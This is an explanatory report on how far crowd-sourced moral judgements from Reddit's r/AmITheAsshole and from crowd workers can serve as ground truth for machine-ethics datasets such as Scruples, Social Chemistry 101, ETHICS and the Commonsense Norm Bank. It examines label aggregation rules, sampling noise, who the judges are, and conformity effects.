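# How reliable crowd-sourced moral judgements are as ground truth for machine ethics datasets

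## What these datasets contain and what their labels claim

A moral judgement dataset is a collection of short descriptions of conduct, called scenarios, each stored with a label giving an answer about whether the conduct was acceptable or who was at fault. Researchers train language models on these datasets to give similar answers in new cases. They also test finished models by counting how often the models' answers match the labels. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations focused mainly on whether a model can match human judgements on curated scenarios.

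*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets and found that their labels come mainly from the discussion site Reddit and from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some datasets use labels from philosophers, psychologists or language models. Reddit users and crowd workers have no particular training in ethics, and there is no answer key to check their judgements against.

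### The forum and its verdicts

The forum that dataset builders use most is r/AmITheAsshole, a section of Reddit that started in 2013 and had 24.5 million members in August 2026. A member describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they behaved badly. Other members reply, and by convention each reply includes one of five codes. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) translated each code into a statement about who was in the wrong and counted how often each code appeared in part of their data.

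| Code | In words | Who is in the wrong | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The person who posted | 29.8% |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved | 4.8% |
| NAH | No assholes here | No one | 8.9% |
| INFO | More information needed | Undecided | 2.1% |

This section uses one of the collected posts as a running example. A salesperson in an insurance company's uniform, carrying flyers, knocks at a door. The householder opens it, says "Sorry, not interested" before the visitor can speak, and closes it again. A friend calls this rude, but the householder thinks it saved both parties some time and asks the forum to judge. All seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the householder. The community verdict is the forum members' collective decision about a case, and here it was NTA.

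Even in this small case, turning the comments into a label adds a claim the commenters may not have made. Taken literally, NTA ("not the asshole") only clears the householder. The dataset also records that the salesperson was in the wrong, which follows only if the commenters knew they could have written NAH ("no assholes here") and chose not to. Perhaps they did, but some may simply have meant "you're fine".

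### Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS

Lourie and colleagues built the Scruples dataset from this forum. It contains 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 individual judgements that a program extracted from the comments. The stories have an average of 19 judgements each, but the median is eight. For each story, the dataset records how many judgements each of the five verdicts received and which verdict received the most.

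Clausen and colleagues reprint another of the stories, in which a smoker walks down a flight of stairs to avoid a man in a wheelchair who is asking people for cigarettes. Seven commenters sided with the smoker and four did not. The majority label, meaning the winning category alone, is the same for the smoker as for the householder at the door. But the label distribution, meaning the share of judges behind each category, is 64% to 36% for the smoker and 100% to 0% for the householder.

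A smaller part of Scruples, called Dilemmas, consists of 10,000 random pairs of actions taken from the posts' titles. For each pair, five crowd workers picked the less ethical action. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) also uses post titles from r/AmITheAsshole, but not the forum's verdicts. These titles make up about 30,000 of its 104,000 one-sentence situations. The others came from a confessions forum, a collection of everyday stories and the archive of the advice column Dear Abby. Crowd workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, as if explaining the basics of acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. A typical rule is "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".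 Workers wrote 292,000 rules in total, then annotated them on 12 further points, including how bad the action is, whether it is legal, and how many people would probably agree.

The rules for a single situation can conflict. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the paper gives four, including that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. Nothing in the dataset settles which should prevail, so a rule of thumb is much more general than a verdict on a case.

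ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, presented as a test of basic moral knowledge, contains more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four of the parts take their names from moral theory:

- In the justice part, a model decides whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable.
- The deontology part, named after theories that rest morality on duties and rules, asks whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a supposed duty really belongs to a role such as teacher.
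- For virtue ethics, a model decides whether a character trait fits the person in a scenario.
- For utilitarianism, the theory that ranks actions by the well-being they produce, it decides which of two situations is more pleasant.

Crowd workers wrote the examples for all four. Other workers then relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. In the justice and deontology parts, for instance, an example was kept only if at least four of five workers gave the same answer.

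The fifth part, commonsense morality, combines about 10,000 short scenarios from crowd workers with about 11,000 longer ones from r/AmITheAsshole. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a forum post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of voters agreed. This rule would have excluded the case of the householder at the door, which had seven comments. It would also have excluded the smoker on the stairs, because the designers wanted clear-cut cases and no dilemmas.

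### The Commonsense Norm Bank

A year later, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) pooled material from all three datasets and two others to train Delphi, a model that answers moral questions about everyday situations. The pool, which they named the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million entries and, in their words, "inherits those judgments as is".

The 1.7 million entries include multiple versions of the same judgements, which Jiang and colleagues created by rewriting the originals. For example, they made one entry from the rule that it is okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend, where the right answer is yes, and another from the reversed rule, that it is wrong to turn down such trips, where the right answer is no. They also presented the actions in the rules as statements and as questions, with and without the situation that had prompted the rule,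 so one crowd worker's rule can appear in six forms. By the paper's counts, about 87% of the entries come from Social Chemistry 101. Scruples contributes under 2%, in the form of paired actions, and ETHICS contributes only its short commonsense scenarios.

All four collections date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers still use them. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares language models with people on 400 of the Social Chemistry rules, each of which 50 workers had labelled. *JETHICS* (2025) recreates the five categories of ETHICS in Japanese, again with sentences that workers wrote. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published the Delphi work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, and the Norm Bank is still available through a request form. In January 2026, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral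 Values from Language Models* (2026) used both the Norm Bank and ETHICS as test data.

### How faults pass from one dataset to the next

Reuse on this scale matters when assessing the quality of the labels. Clausen and colleagues drew a family tree of their 45 datasets and concluded that the "vast majority" go back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry 101. Their table supports a somewhat weaker claim. It puts 27 datasets, including those three, in the group that derive from one another, and 18 in the independent group. So at most 24 of the other 42 datasets descend from the three, which is still more than half.

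Some of the derived datasets copied old items outright, and others only used them as models for new ones. Copying carries over the most from the original dataset. For example, Moral Stories, one of the two other datasets in the Norm Bank, takes norms from Social Chemistry 101 and pairs each with a short story written by a crowd worker. In each story, one action follows the norm and is labelled moral, and another breaks it and is labelled immoral. If the worker who wrote the original norm was careless or just eccentric, both labels are wrong, however well the story is written. Jiang and colleagues kept these labels when they added Moral Stories to the Norm Bank.

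MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took its moral questions from ETHICS. They ask which of two people did something clearly wrong by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020. Clausen and colleagues found that the French and German translations of MMLU keep the phrase about the United States. A model tested in French is therefore still answering a question about American opinion, which no one can tell from its score alone.

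Faults in a dataset are also harder to find for researchers who did not create it. The public release of Social Chemistry 101 has no information on who the workers were, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had to rely on a request to the dataset's creators for their age, gender and income. Clausen and colleagues say there is no such information for ETHICS. Related datasets also cannot be used to validate each other. ETHICS and the moral questions in MMLU are much the same test, so a good score on both is little more evidence than a good score on one.

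Clausen and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the datasets lack a properly defined theoretical basis, but their detailed count is higher, at 17 of 45. Nine of these name a moral or psychological theory without explaining it, and eight give no basis at all. A single sentence of explanation was enough to count as a defined basis. For three datasets, the reviewers could not tell whether the labels were about what people think or about what is right.

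### What people think and what is right

The rest of this report relies on that last distinction, between descriptive and normative claims. A descriptive claim is about what people judge to be right or wrong, such as "seven forum members thought the householder did nothing wrong" or "most Americans would side with the householder". A normative claim, such as "the householder did nothing wrong", is about what is right or wrong. Either kind can be true while the other is false. The friend in the story might agree that the seven forum members held this view and still think the householder was rude.

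Lourie et al., Forbes et al. and Jiang et al. all say explicitly that their data are descriptive. Jiang et al. add that they do not endorse particular judgements in the Norm Bank as correct. Critics of Delphi have disputed whether a system that gives moral answers can remain merely descriptive.

ETHICS is difficult to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues present its commonsense part as a test of what *should be*, in contrast to earlier tests of what *is*, but much of their procedure gathers opinion. Workers who ranked situations for the utilitarianism part had to do so from the point of view of a typical person from the US. When the researchers tried the justice and deontology examples on the language model GPT-3, their prompt began "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable". These are descriptive questions, even though they appear under normative headings. Clausen and colleagues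 reach the same conclusion about the dataset, and they doubt that some of the items are about morality at all. In one example from the utilitarianism part, a person climbs onto a roof and looks into the distance, and the better situation is the one with clear weather.

The ETHICS approach still has some merit. If a dataset keeps only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as kicking a dog, common opinion and moral truth may well coincide in most of them. But this assumes that common opinion can be trusted in such cases, which the votes alone cannot establish.

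The difference between a descriptive and a normative reading matters in practice when a label serves as ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct when they train or score a model. In the door case, the ground truth is that the salesperson was in the wrong, so a model that sides with the friend loses a point. The score is the same whether we take the model to have misjudged the forum's opinion or to have made a moral mistake. The human comparison in ETHICS is ambiguous in the same way. Annotators in India matched the American labels on the short commonsense scenarios 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. If some were sincere disagreements, the Indian annotators made no moral error in those cases as long as the labels only describe American opinion. But if the labels state what is right, one side or the other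 is wrong.

In measurement theory, reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. In the door case, someone could test it by posting the same story to the forum next month and checking whether the verdict is still NTA. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is claimed to capture, so it depends on the claim. Seven comments are some evidence of what forum members think about the closed door. They are poorer evidence of what Americans in general think, and poorer still of what salespeople think. A forum could be highly reliable, returning NTA every month for ten years, and still be a bad guide to opinion outside it.

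### Three questions about a label

Asking whether a label is correct therefore raises three questions, and people who defend or attack these datasets often answer one as if it were another.

Was the text read correctly? Somebody, usually with the help of a program, counted seven comments as NTA. A comment may have been sarcastic, or may have quoted another person's code to disagree with it. This is the easiest of the three questions to check, since anyone with access to the thread can read the comments. The same question arises when a language model infers other properties of the discussion, known as extracted features, such as its topic or how certain a commenter sounds. These can also be checked against the original text, though readers may disagree about how certain a comment sounds, but not about whether it contains the letters NTA.

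A label can accurately record the comments in a thread and still misrepresent what the forum's members think. Suppose one member in five thinks the householder was rude. Seven members picked at random would still all side with the householder about one time in five (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). Commenters are also not a random sample, because they choose which threads to answer and can see what others have written. Testing whether a label reflects the group's view requires asking more people, choosing them better and asking them again. It also requires defining the group, which the documentation of these datasets often does only vaguely.

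The methods that worked so far cannot show whether the group is right. The friend could read all thousand comments, count them correctly, and still think the salesperson should at least have had the chance to say hello. Whether the householder did wrong depends on questions such as whether a stranger who calls uninvited is owed a hearing, and how much of a burden courtesy is when the answer will be no anyway. Rereading the thread will not settle these questions, and neither will another thousand commenters, unless there is some reason to think that large numbers of people tend towards the truth in moral matters, which is disputed.

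## How forum comments become a label

A program extracted the seven NTA verdicts in the door case from the comments. Whoever wrote the program had to decide which comments to read, how to handle a comment that contains two codes, and what to call the result.

### From thread to tally in Scruples

Lourie and colleagues started from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit posts and comments. Their program first removed deleted material, anything by a moderator and anything too short. When they sorted a sample by hand, they marked 56.2% of the posts and 20.5% of the comments for removal.

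The program then filtered the posts by their title tags. The forum requires each title to begin with a tag, usually AITA ("am I the asshole") for something that has happened or WIBTA ("would I be the asshole") for something the poster is considering. The program kept posts with either of these tags and dropped those tagged META, which are about the forum itself.

The text of the post needed more care, because people edit their posts after reading the replies. An edit such as "OK, I was wrong, I've apologised" would reveal the answer to a model that is supposed to predict it. A bot on the forum saves a copy of each original post in the comments, so Lourie and colleagues used that copy and discarded posts that had none. A smaller problem remains, because commenters who arrived after an edit judged a different text from the one in the dataset, and some of them had also read the poster's answers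 to other people's questions. For *‘Am I the Bad One’?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) instead downloaded about 175,000 posts from 2020 and 2021 as they stood, with a field showing whether the poster had edited each one.

Scruples counts only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post. A code in a reply to another comment may be part of an argument ("how can you say NTA?"), and its writer has read at least one other opinion. The forum also ignores codes in these replies when it sets a verdict.

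The program found the codes with regular expressions, search patterns that also catch spelling variants. Some comments contain several codes. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that begins "NTA and anyone voting YTA or ESH" and another that begins "50% NTA, 50% YTA". A program that always took the first code would read the first comment correctly but count the second as a full vote for NTA. Lourie and colleagues wrote rules for such cases, and when they checked 625 comments by hand, they found the extraction mostly accurate.

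The last step was to count the codes for each story (626,714 codes across all stories) and record the most frequent code as the story's label.

### How the forum sets its own tag

Many researchers use the verdict displayed on the thread, which Reddit calls its flair, instead of doing their own count. Published accounts disagree about how the flair is decided. Alhassan and colleagues give three explanations: the majority of commenters, the verdict with the most upvotes, and the top-voted comment. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, call the flair "moderator-assigned". Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, treat it as the majority's judgement. According to The Ringer (2020), a bot works out a consensus after 24 hours.

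*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-documented account, citing the forum's own FAQ. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. After 18 hours, a bot labels the thread with the verdict code from the highest-scoring comment. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule and adds that the verdict is then locked. The official tag is therefore one person's verdict, chosen by other members' votes, without a count of how many commenters agreed with it.

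The 24-hour period reported in The Ringer may be an earlier setting or a mistake. The Ringer also dates the bot to about 2019. If that is right, many of the tags in Nguyen and colleagues' collection, which goes back to 2013, came about in some other way.

According to the bot's statistics for November 2022 to April 2023, published on the web page *amitheasshole flairs*, the average thread had 140 comments, and the eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. It then had more than 17 hours to collect votes before the bot checked the thread. Munir and colleagues object that the rule ignores late details and counter-arguments. They also suspect that it favours whoever is awake, so that North Americans may end up judging a family dispute in Asia.

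### One thread, four labels

The label a thread receives can depend on the rule used to choose it, as this invented example shows. A woman's flatmate sets an alarm for 5 a.m. every day and sleeps through it. One day she goes into his room and turns it off, and he misses his shift. Of the twenty people who reply with a code, eight choose NTA, seven YTA, four ESH and one NAH. After 18 hours the top comment is a YTA with 900 points, ahead of an ESH with 850. People keep voting, and when a researcher downloads the thread a week later, the ESH comment leads by 1,400 points to 1,100.

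| Rule | Label for the alarm thread |
|---|---|
| Official tag, set after 18 hours | YTA |
| Top-voted comment at download | ESH |
| Most frequent code among the comments | NTA |
| Full distribution of the comments | 40% NTA, 35% YTA, 20% ESH, 5% NAH |

All four labels accurately record the thread, but a model that answers NTA would be wrong under the first two rules and right under the third. Under the fourth, its score would depend on how much weight it gave the other answers.

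Researchers use all of these rules. Nguyen and colleagues, Alhassan and colleagues, and Li and colleagues rely on the official tag. When 946 posts lacked the tag, Nguyen and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the top comment. This worked for only 26 posts, presumably because the other top comments contained no code. Scruples includes both the most frequent code and the full tally.

Munir and colleagues take the code from each post's highest-scoring comment in a downloaded archive and call it the "majority label". In the alarm thread, that label would be ESH, which four of the twenty people chose. Their main result is that their own method overturned 62% of "majority-vote" verdicts, but these were the top comments' verdicts in 600 posts picked for high disagreement. In such posts the top comment is especially likely to differ from what most commenters wrote, so the figure could be quite different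 against a real count of commenters' verdicts.

Munir and colleagues use a fifth rule, which weights comments by how well they are argued. For each comment, the language model GPT-5.1 records whether the commenter sees harm, intent, empathy and an apology in the poster's conduct. It also rates the comment's reasoning on five scales from 1 to 5. On harm and intent, for example, the comment's weight is the sum of its justification and deliberation scores, multiplied by its score for lack of bias. A solver program then looks for the four yes-or-no answers that contradict the least total weight. The published algorithm doesn't link the four answers to each other, so the result is the same as a weighted vote on each. Munir and colleagues give the example of one expert comment of weight 50 defeating ten poor ones of weight 5 each, but the ten also total 50, so the result would be a tie.

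Fixed rules turn the four answers into a verdict. No harm gives NTA and intentional harm gives YTA. Accidental harm gives NAH if the poster showed empathy or apologised, and ESH otherwise. The rules do not use the codes that the commenters wrote, so the verdicts are not the community's, and ESH no longer means that everyone was at fault. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time, which is some evidence that its verdicts are sensible.

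### Comments or votes

Chen and colleagues counted comments rather than votes when they built MORALMOMENTS, a set of 135 forum posts with 54,827 verdicts. They give two reasons. Reddit supplies only the total score at the time of download, so another team that downloads the same thread later will get different numbers. Votes also concentrate on the majority or official verdict, because people tend to follow those who voted before them.

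Alhassan and colleagues remark that readers may upvote a comment because it contributes something or is noteworthy in some other way, so an upvote does not necessarily mean agreement. A funny YTA comment can collect points from people who would have said NTA. The score also doesn't show how divided voters were, since a score of 100 could come from 100 upvotes and no downvotes or from 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes.

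Votes have some advantages over comments. Someone who finds their own view already well put has little reason to write it again, so a count of comments may understate the most common opinion. Votes can also reflect the views of people who read but never write. In August 2026 the forum's page showed 2.8 million weekly visitors and 130,000 weekly contributions. Comments still seem the better choice for a dataset that others are supposed to check and reuse, since anyone with the archived thread can count them again. However, the resulting label describes the views of people who comment, who are probably a small part of the readership.

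### Merging five verdicts into two

Many studies reduce the five codes to two. Chen et al. and Alhassan et al. merge YTA with ESH, and NTA with NAH. Nguyen et al. do the same when they need a two-way comparison. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) also uses this grouping, on the grounds that ESH counts the poster among those at fault. Studies usually drop INFO, since a commenter who asks for more information has not reached a verdict.

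The four remaining codes answer two separate questions, one about the poster and one about the other party:

| | Other party at fault | Other party not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Poster at fault** | ESH | YTA |
| **Poster not at fault** | NTA | NAH |

Merging the verdicts into two classes records whether the poster was at fault but discards whether the other party was. In the data that Alhassan and colleagues used, 4,966 of the 24,105 posts in the "at fault" class, about one in five, had been ESH (both sides at fault). Of the 86,613 posts in the other class, 7,901, about one in eleven, had been NAH (neither side at fault). A model trained on the merged labels is not trained to distinguish posters who had a fair grievance from those who did not.

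Merging also changes how much people seem to disagree. If ten commenters say YTA and ten say ESH, the merged label is unanimous even though they disagree about the other party. If ten say NTA and ten say ESH, all twenty think the other party behaved badly, but the merged result is an even split. Merging can also change the most common verdict. In the alarm thread, NTA has the most comments, but after merging, eleven commenters find the woman at fault and nine do not.

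The merged label is safer in one respect. In the door case, it marks the householder as not at fault and, unlike the label in Scruples, does not cover the salesperson. That is enough to study whether posters behaved acceptably, but not to train a model to give advice on a quarrel between two people.

Li and colleagues merge NAH into NTA but use only YTA for the other class, so ESH falls in neither. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) keeps all five codes for its 1,000 posts, so the models tested can answer that nobody was at fault.

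### The rarer verdicts in two datasets

ESH, NAH and INFO made up 15.8% of the judgements in Scruples. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) drew the Moral Dilemma Dataset, described in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, from 684,360 direct replies to posts from the second half of 2024. They kept only NTA and YTA, which they report made up 98.6% of all evaluations, leaving just 1.4% for the other three codes.

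Their next sentence gives NTA as 63% and YTA as 27%, which adds up to 90%. The two sentences may use different totals. If 63% and 27% are shares of all direct replies, including those without a code, then about 9% of replies had no code and the 98.6% could still be right. Alternatively, the 98.6% may be a mistake, with the rarer codes making up about 10%. The 27% could also be a misprint for 37%, in which case the two shares would describe the comments left after the others were removed.

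Figures from other years help to choose between them:

| Source | Period | Unit | NTA | YTA | Other codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Nov 2018 to Apr 2019 | Comments | 54.4% | 29.8% | 15.8% |
| Alhassan and colleagues | 2020 to 2021 | Official tags | 71.1% | 17.3% | 11.6% (without INFO) |
| *amitheasshole flairs* | Nov 2022 to Apr 2023 | Official tags | 72% | 16% | 11% |
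| Russo and colleagues | Jul to Dec 2024 | Comments | 63% | 27% | 1.4% as stated, 10% by subtraction |

A thread normally gets an ESH, NAH or INFO tag only if its top comment has that code. About 11% of threads got one of these tags in 2022 and 2023. If only 1.4% of comments had one of these codes, those comments would have had to reach the top about eight times as often as expected from their share of all comments. Members' habits may have changed between April 2023 and July 2024, but hardly by that much. The 10% figure is therefore more believable, though only a recount of the raw comments could confirm it. If it is correct, most of the gap between the two datasets disappears, and changes in the forum or differences in pattern matching could explain the rest.

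If the true share is 10%, dropping the three codes also matters more than it seems to. Suppose 40 people answer NAH, 40 NTA and 10 YTA. Dropping the NAH comments lowers the share who find the poster's conduct acceptable from 89% to 80%, because it excludes half of the people who held that view.

The official tags in the table contain a larger share of NTA than the comments do, but this probably has more to do with changes in the forum than with the top-comment rule. Nguyen and colleagues found that NTA made up 55.1% of official tags in 2019, almost the same as its share of comments in Scruples, and its share of tags rose only later.

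### How noisy a small tally is

Even with perfect extraction and an agreed rule, a handful of comments can give the wrong answer about the community. Suppose 60% of members would say NTA to a story and 40% would say YTA, and eight of them vote independently. The chance that exactly *k* of the eight say NTA is

C(8, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(8−*k*),

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of eight. The majority comes out wrong when *k* is 3 or less. Adding up the four cases gives 0.124 + 0.041 + 0.008 + 0.001, or about 17%. A four-four tie has a probability of 70 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4⁴, about 23%. The tally therefore gives the right majority only 59% of the time.

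| Members who would say NTA | Votes | Wrong majority | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 17% | 23% |
| 60% | 32 | 9% | 7% |
| 60% | 50 | 6% | 4% |
| 80% | 8 | 1% | 5% |

The median story in Scruples has eight judgements. The Moral Dilemma Dataset has an average of 32 per dilemma, and Chen and colleagues required at least 50. Eight votes are usually enough to identify the majority view when opinion is lopsided, as the last row shows, so the errors are concentrated in the divided cases. If a coin toss settled ties, a model that always predicted the community's true majority would still be marked wrong on about 29% of stories with eight votes where the community was split 60–40.

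The real figure may be worse, because commenters can read earlier verdicts before writing their own, and eight people who influence each other provide less information than eight who judge independently. Collecting more comments from the same thread reduces random error but does not fully remove this problem. If the first few verdicts influenced later commenters, even a tally of 500 can be skewed.

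## Who judges, and whether they would judge the same way again

Even a long thread can misrepresent a forum's members if the people who comment are unusual or have influenced each other. Some commenters might also judge the same story differently if they read it again a month later.

### Who comments on the forum

Reddit accounts are anonymous, but people who post to r/AmITheAsshole often state their age and gender in the story, such as "F29". Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, used these details to find out who comments. They searched 456,200 posts from 2014 to 2022 with both a pattern-matching program and a language model, and kept a result only when the two agreed. The program on its own took "I'm 24" to mean a 24-year-old man. They then looked for comments the same accounts had left on other people's posts.

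The search found 105,376 users, 69% of them women, with a median birth year of 1998. Hou and colleagues then kept only adults' comments that contained a clear verdict, and dropped anyone who had commented more than 100 times. Women wrote 81% of the remaining 126,716 comments. The median commenter was 26, and the 90th percentile was 38.

This method misses the 89% of about 1.94 million commenting accounts that had never posted a story and so had given no age or gender. Women may also be more willing than men to state their gender in a post, which would inflate their share. It is less surprising that the commenters are young, since *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29.

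An unusual mix of commenters matters only if different groups judge differently. Hou and colleagues found that commenters of the poster's own gender were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear the poster, after adjusting for factors such as the post's topic and length. The effect was 5.43 points when the poster and the other party were of different genders, and close to zero when they were of the same gender. Commenters were also slightly more lenient towards posters near their own age, though this effect faded among older commenters.

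These effects are too small to change most verdicts. Suppose a woman posts about a quarrel with her boyfriend. If women write 81% of the comments instead of 50%, the gender effect raises the share who clear her by 0.31 × 5.43, or about 1.7 percentage points. That could change the verdict in a thread that was already close to even, but in hardly any other. The calculation covers only this bias, and young women on Reddit may differ from the general public in other ways, such as in what they think adult children owe their parents.

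There is also some dispute about whether the forum is harder on men. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that, in posts from 2017 to 2019, users who described themselves as male were more likely to be judged at fault. Hou and colleagues cite a later causal analysis by Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales that found no gender bias in the forum's judgements. Both results could be right, because an unbiased forum would judge men at fault more often if they posted about worse behaviour.

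### Who does the paid work

Datasets often include less information about their crowd workers than Reddit users volunteer about themselves. ETHICS has no demographic information on its workers, and the public release of Social Chemistry 101 leaves it out. Studies that do describe their paid participants show how much these groups can vary.

Chen and colleagues recruited 2,159 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in online studies. They asked mainly for adults who were fluent in English. Half were men, and the average age was 38.7. About 39% lived in the United States, 24% in South Africa and 12% in the United Kingdom. Yudkin and colleagues had 1,227 online workers judge forum posts, and 58% of these workers were women.

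Readers therefore learn little about whose opinion a label records from the phrase "crowd workers". A researcher who wanted American views but required only fluent English could end up with a sample like the one Chen and colleagues recruited, in which most people live outside the United States. Quality requirements narrow the group further. A kidney-allocation study described below accepted only people who had completed at least 50 earlier tasks on Prolific and had an approval rating of at least 98%. These people are probably careful readers, but they are also well practised at answering surveys.

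### One side of the story

Commenters on the forum hear about a conflict from one of the people involved. Yudkin and colleagues estimated that in 89% of posts this was the person whose conduct was in question. In the door case, the householder tells the story. The salesperson might remember a slammed door or a ruder tone, but has no chance to say so. A commenter who suspects something is missing can answer INFO, but the householder will write that reply too.

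A verdict therefore applies only to the story as told. This causes little trouble when researchers test a model on the same text, because the model and the commenters have the same information, but it causes more when someone treats the label as a finding about the people in the story. The commenters could not know whether the salesperson had really done anything wrong.

The stories are also an unrepresentative sample of human conduct, since people tend to post when they are in doubt. Someone who has plainly done something terrible has little reason to ask. Yudkin and colleagues found that posts about cheating drew at-fault verdicts 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.2% for posts about intentional harm. They warn that this doesn't mean cheating is worse than intentional harm in general, because the most serious cases of harm probably never reach the forum.

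### Do other people agree with the forum?

Yudkin and colleagues examined how closely the forum resembles the wider population. Their main dataset contains 369,161 posts from April 2018 to July 2021, with 11.3 million comments. Three of the researchers read about 500 posts and identified 29 kinds of dilemma, including broken promises, unintended harm and impoliteness. Paid workers sorted 5,090 posts into these kinds, and a language model trained on their answers sorted the rest.

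For each post, the researchers calculated the share of verdicts that put the poster at fault, giving more weight to comments with more upvotes. They then repeated the calculation without the upvotes and got nearly the same shares, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). So although the choice between counting comments and counting votes changed the label of the alarm thread, it makes little difference in most threads.

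A follow-up study used a sample of Americans chosen to match the census. Each person described a time they had worried about being in the wrong, and 510 of the descriptions were usable. A separate group of 144 people sorted these stories into the 29 kinds and rated how wrong the writer had been. Kinds that were more common on the forum also tended to be more common in the sample (correlation 0.73), and kinds that the forum condemned more also tended to be condemned more by the 144 raters (correlation 0.68).

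The follow-up did compare verdicts, but only as averages for each kind of dilemma. Two groups can agree that cheating is generally worse than failing to do what a relative wants, and still disagree about many individual cases of both. A correlation is also unaffected by overall harshness, so it would be just as high if one group condemned people 20 percentage points more often in every kind of dilemma. The census-matched Americans supplied the stories, but the ratings came from the 144, whom the paper does not describe as representative.

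An earlier part of the project is more useful for judging labels. The workers who sorted the 5,090 posts also gave their own verdicts on them, so Yudkin and colleagues could compare the workers' verdicts with the forum's post by post, and found a correlation of 0.59. They took this as support for the idea that the forum's evaluations generalise to the broader population, which seems generous, since the workers were not a representative sample either.

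Part of the mismatch is chance, because each post had an average of just 3.4 workers. To see how much, suppose that the workers had been forum members picked at random, and that the posts' true at-fault shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. (The researchers chose equal numbers of cleared, condemned and controversial posts, so this is not far-fetched.) The true shares would have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083. Sampling 3.4 votes per post would add a variance of about (1/6)/3.4, or 0.049. The expected correlation would then be

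√(0.083 / (0.083 + 0.049)) ≈ 0.79.

The actual figure is well below this. Either the workers saw some of the conflicts differently from the forum, or a feature of the forum, such as its upvotes or comment order, had shifted its results.

### What happens when people see how others judged

In a preregistered experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing other people's verdicts changes moral judgements. Each of the 2,159 participants read two of the 135 forum stories in MORALMOMENTS. They decided whether the poster was at fault and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

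Participants then saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One used a picture of 100 people to show what percentage of forum members had agreed and disagreed with them. Another showed how many members on each side had sounded certain, as classified by a language model. A third showed both. The control group saw neither and instead picked a topic label for the story. Everyone then gave their verdict and confidence again.

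Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person changed their verdict or kept it with less confidence, and as strengthened if the person kept it with more confidence.

| Information shown | Weakened | Of all judgements, verdict changed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 5.3% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Certainty of each side | 10.6% | 6.6% | 10.8% |
| How the forum divided | 15.9% | 8.9% | 11.8% |
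| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

Seeing only how opinion was divided, with no arguments or new facts about the story, tripled the rate at which participants weakened their judgements. It also tripled the rate at which they strengthened them, presumably because many learned that the forum agreed with them. Some participants resisted, including one who wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

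Among people who saw only the division, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened their verdicts, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. This gap is less reliable than the figures in the table because people were randomly assigned to see the forum's verdicts, but not to disagree with them. People with an unusual first verdict may have been less sure of it, or may have misread the story and noticed on a second look.

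To estimate roughly how such an effect could change a tally, suppose a group splits 60–40 and every weakening is a change of verdict. The majority would gain 27.3% of the 40, about 11 points, and lose 7.9% of the 60, about 5 points, making the split 66–34. In the experiment, just over half of the weakenings (95 of 170) were changes of verdict, so a realistic shift might be three or four points. That is larger than the effect of having mostly women in the comments, but still modest for one exposure.

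### From the experiment to a live thread

In a real thread the effect might build up, because each newcomer sees a tally that earlier newcomers have already shifted. Reddit readers can also read other people's comments before forming an opinion, which may make them easier to influence than the participants were. The participants had to give a verdict before they saw anyone else's, and people often like to stand by what they have said.

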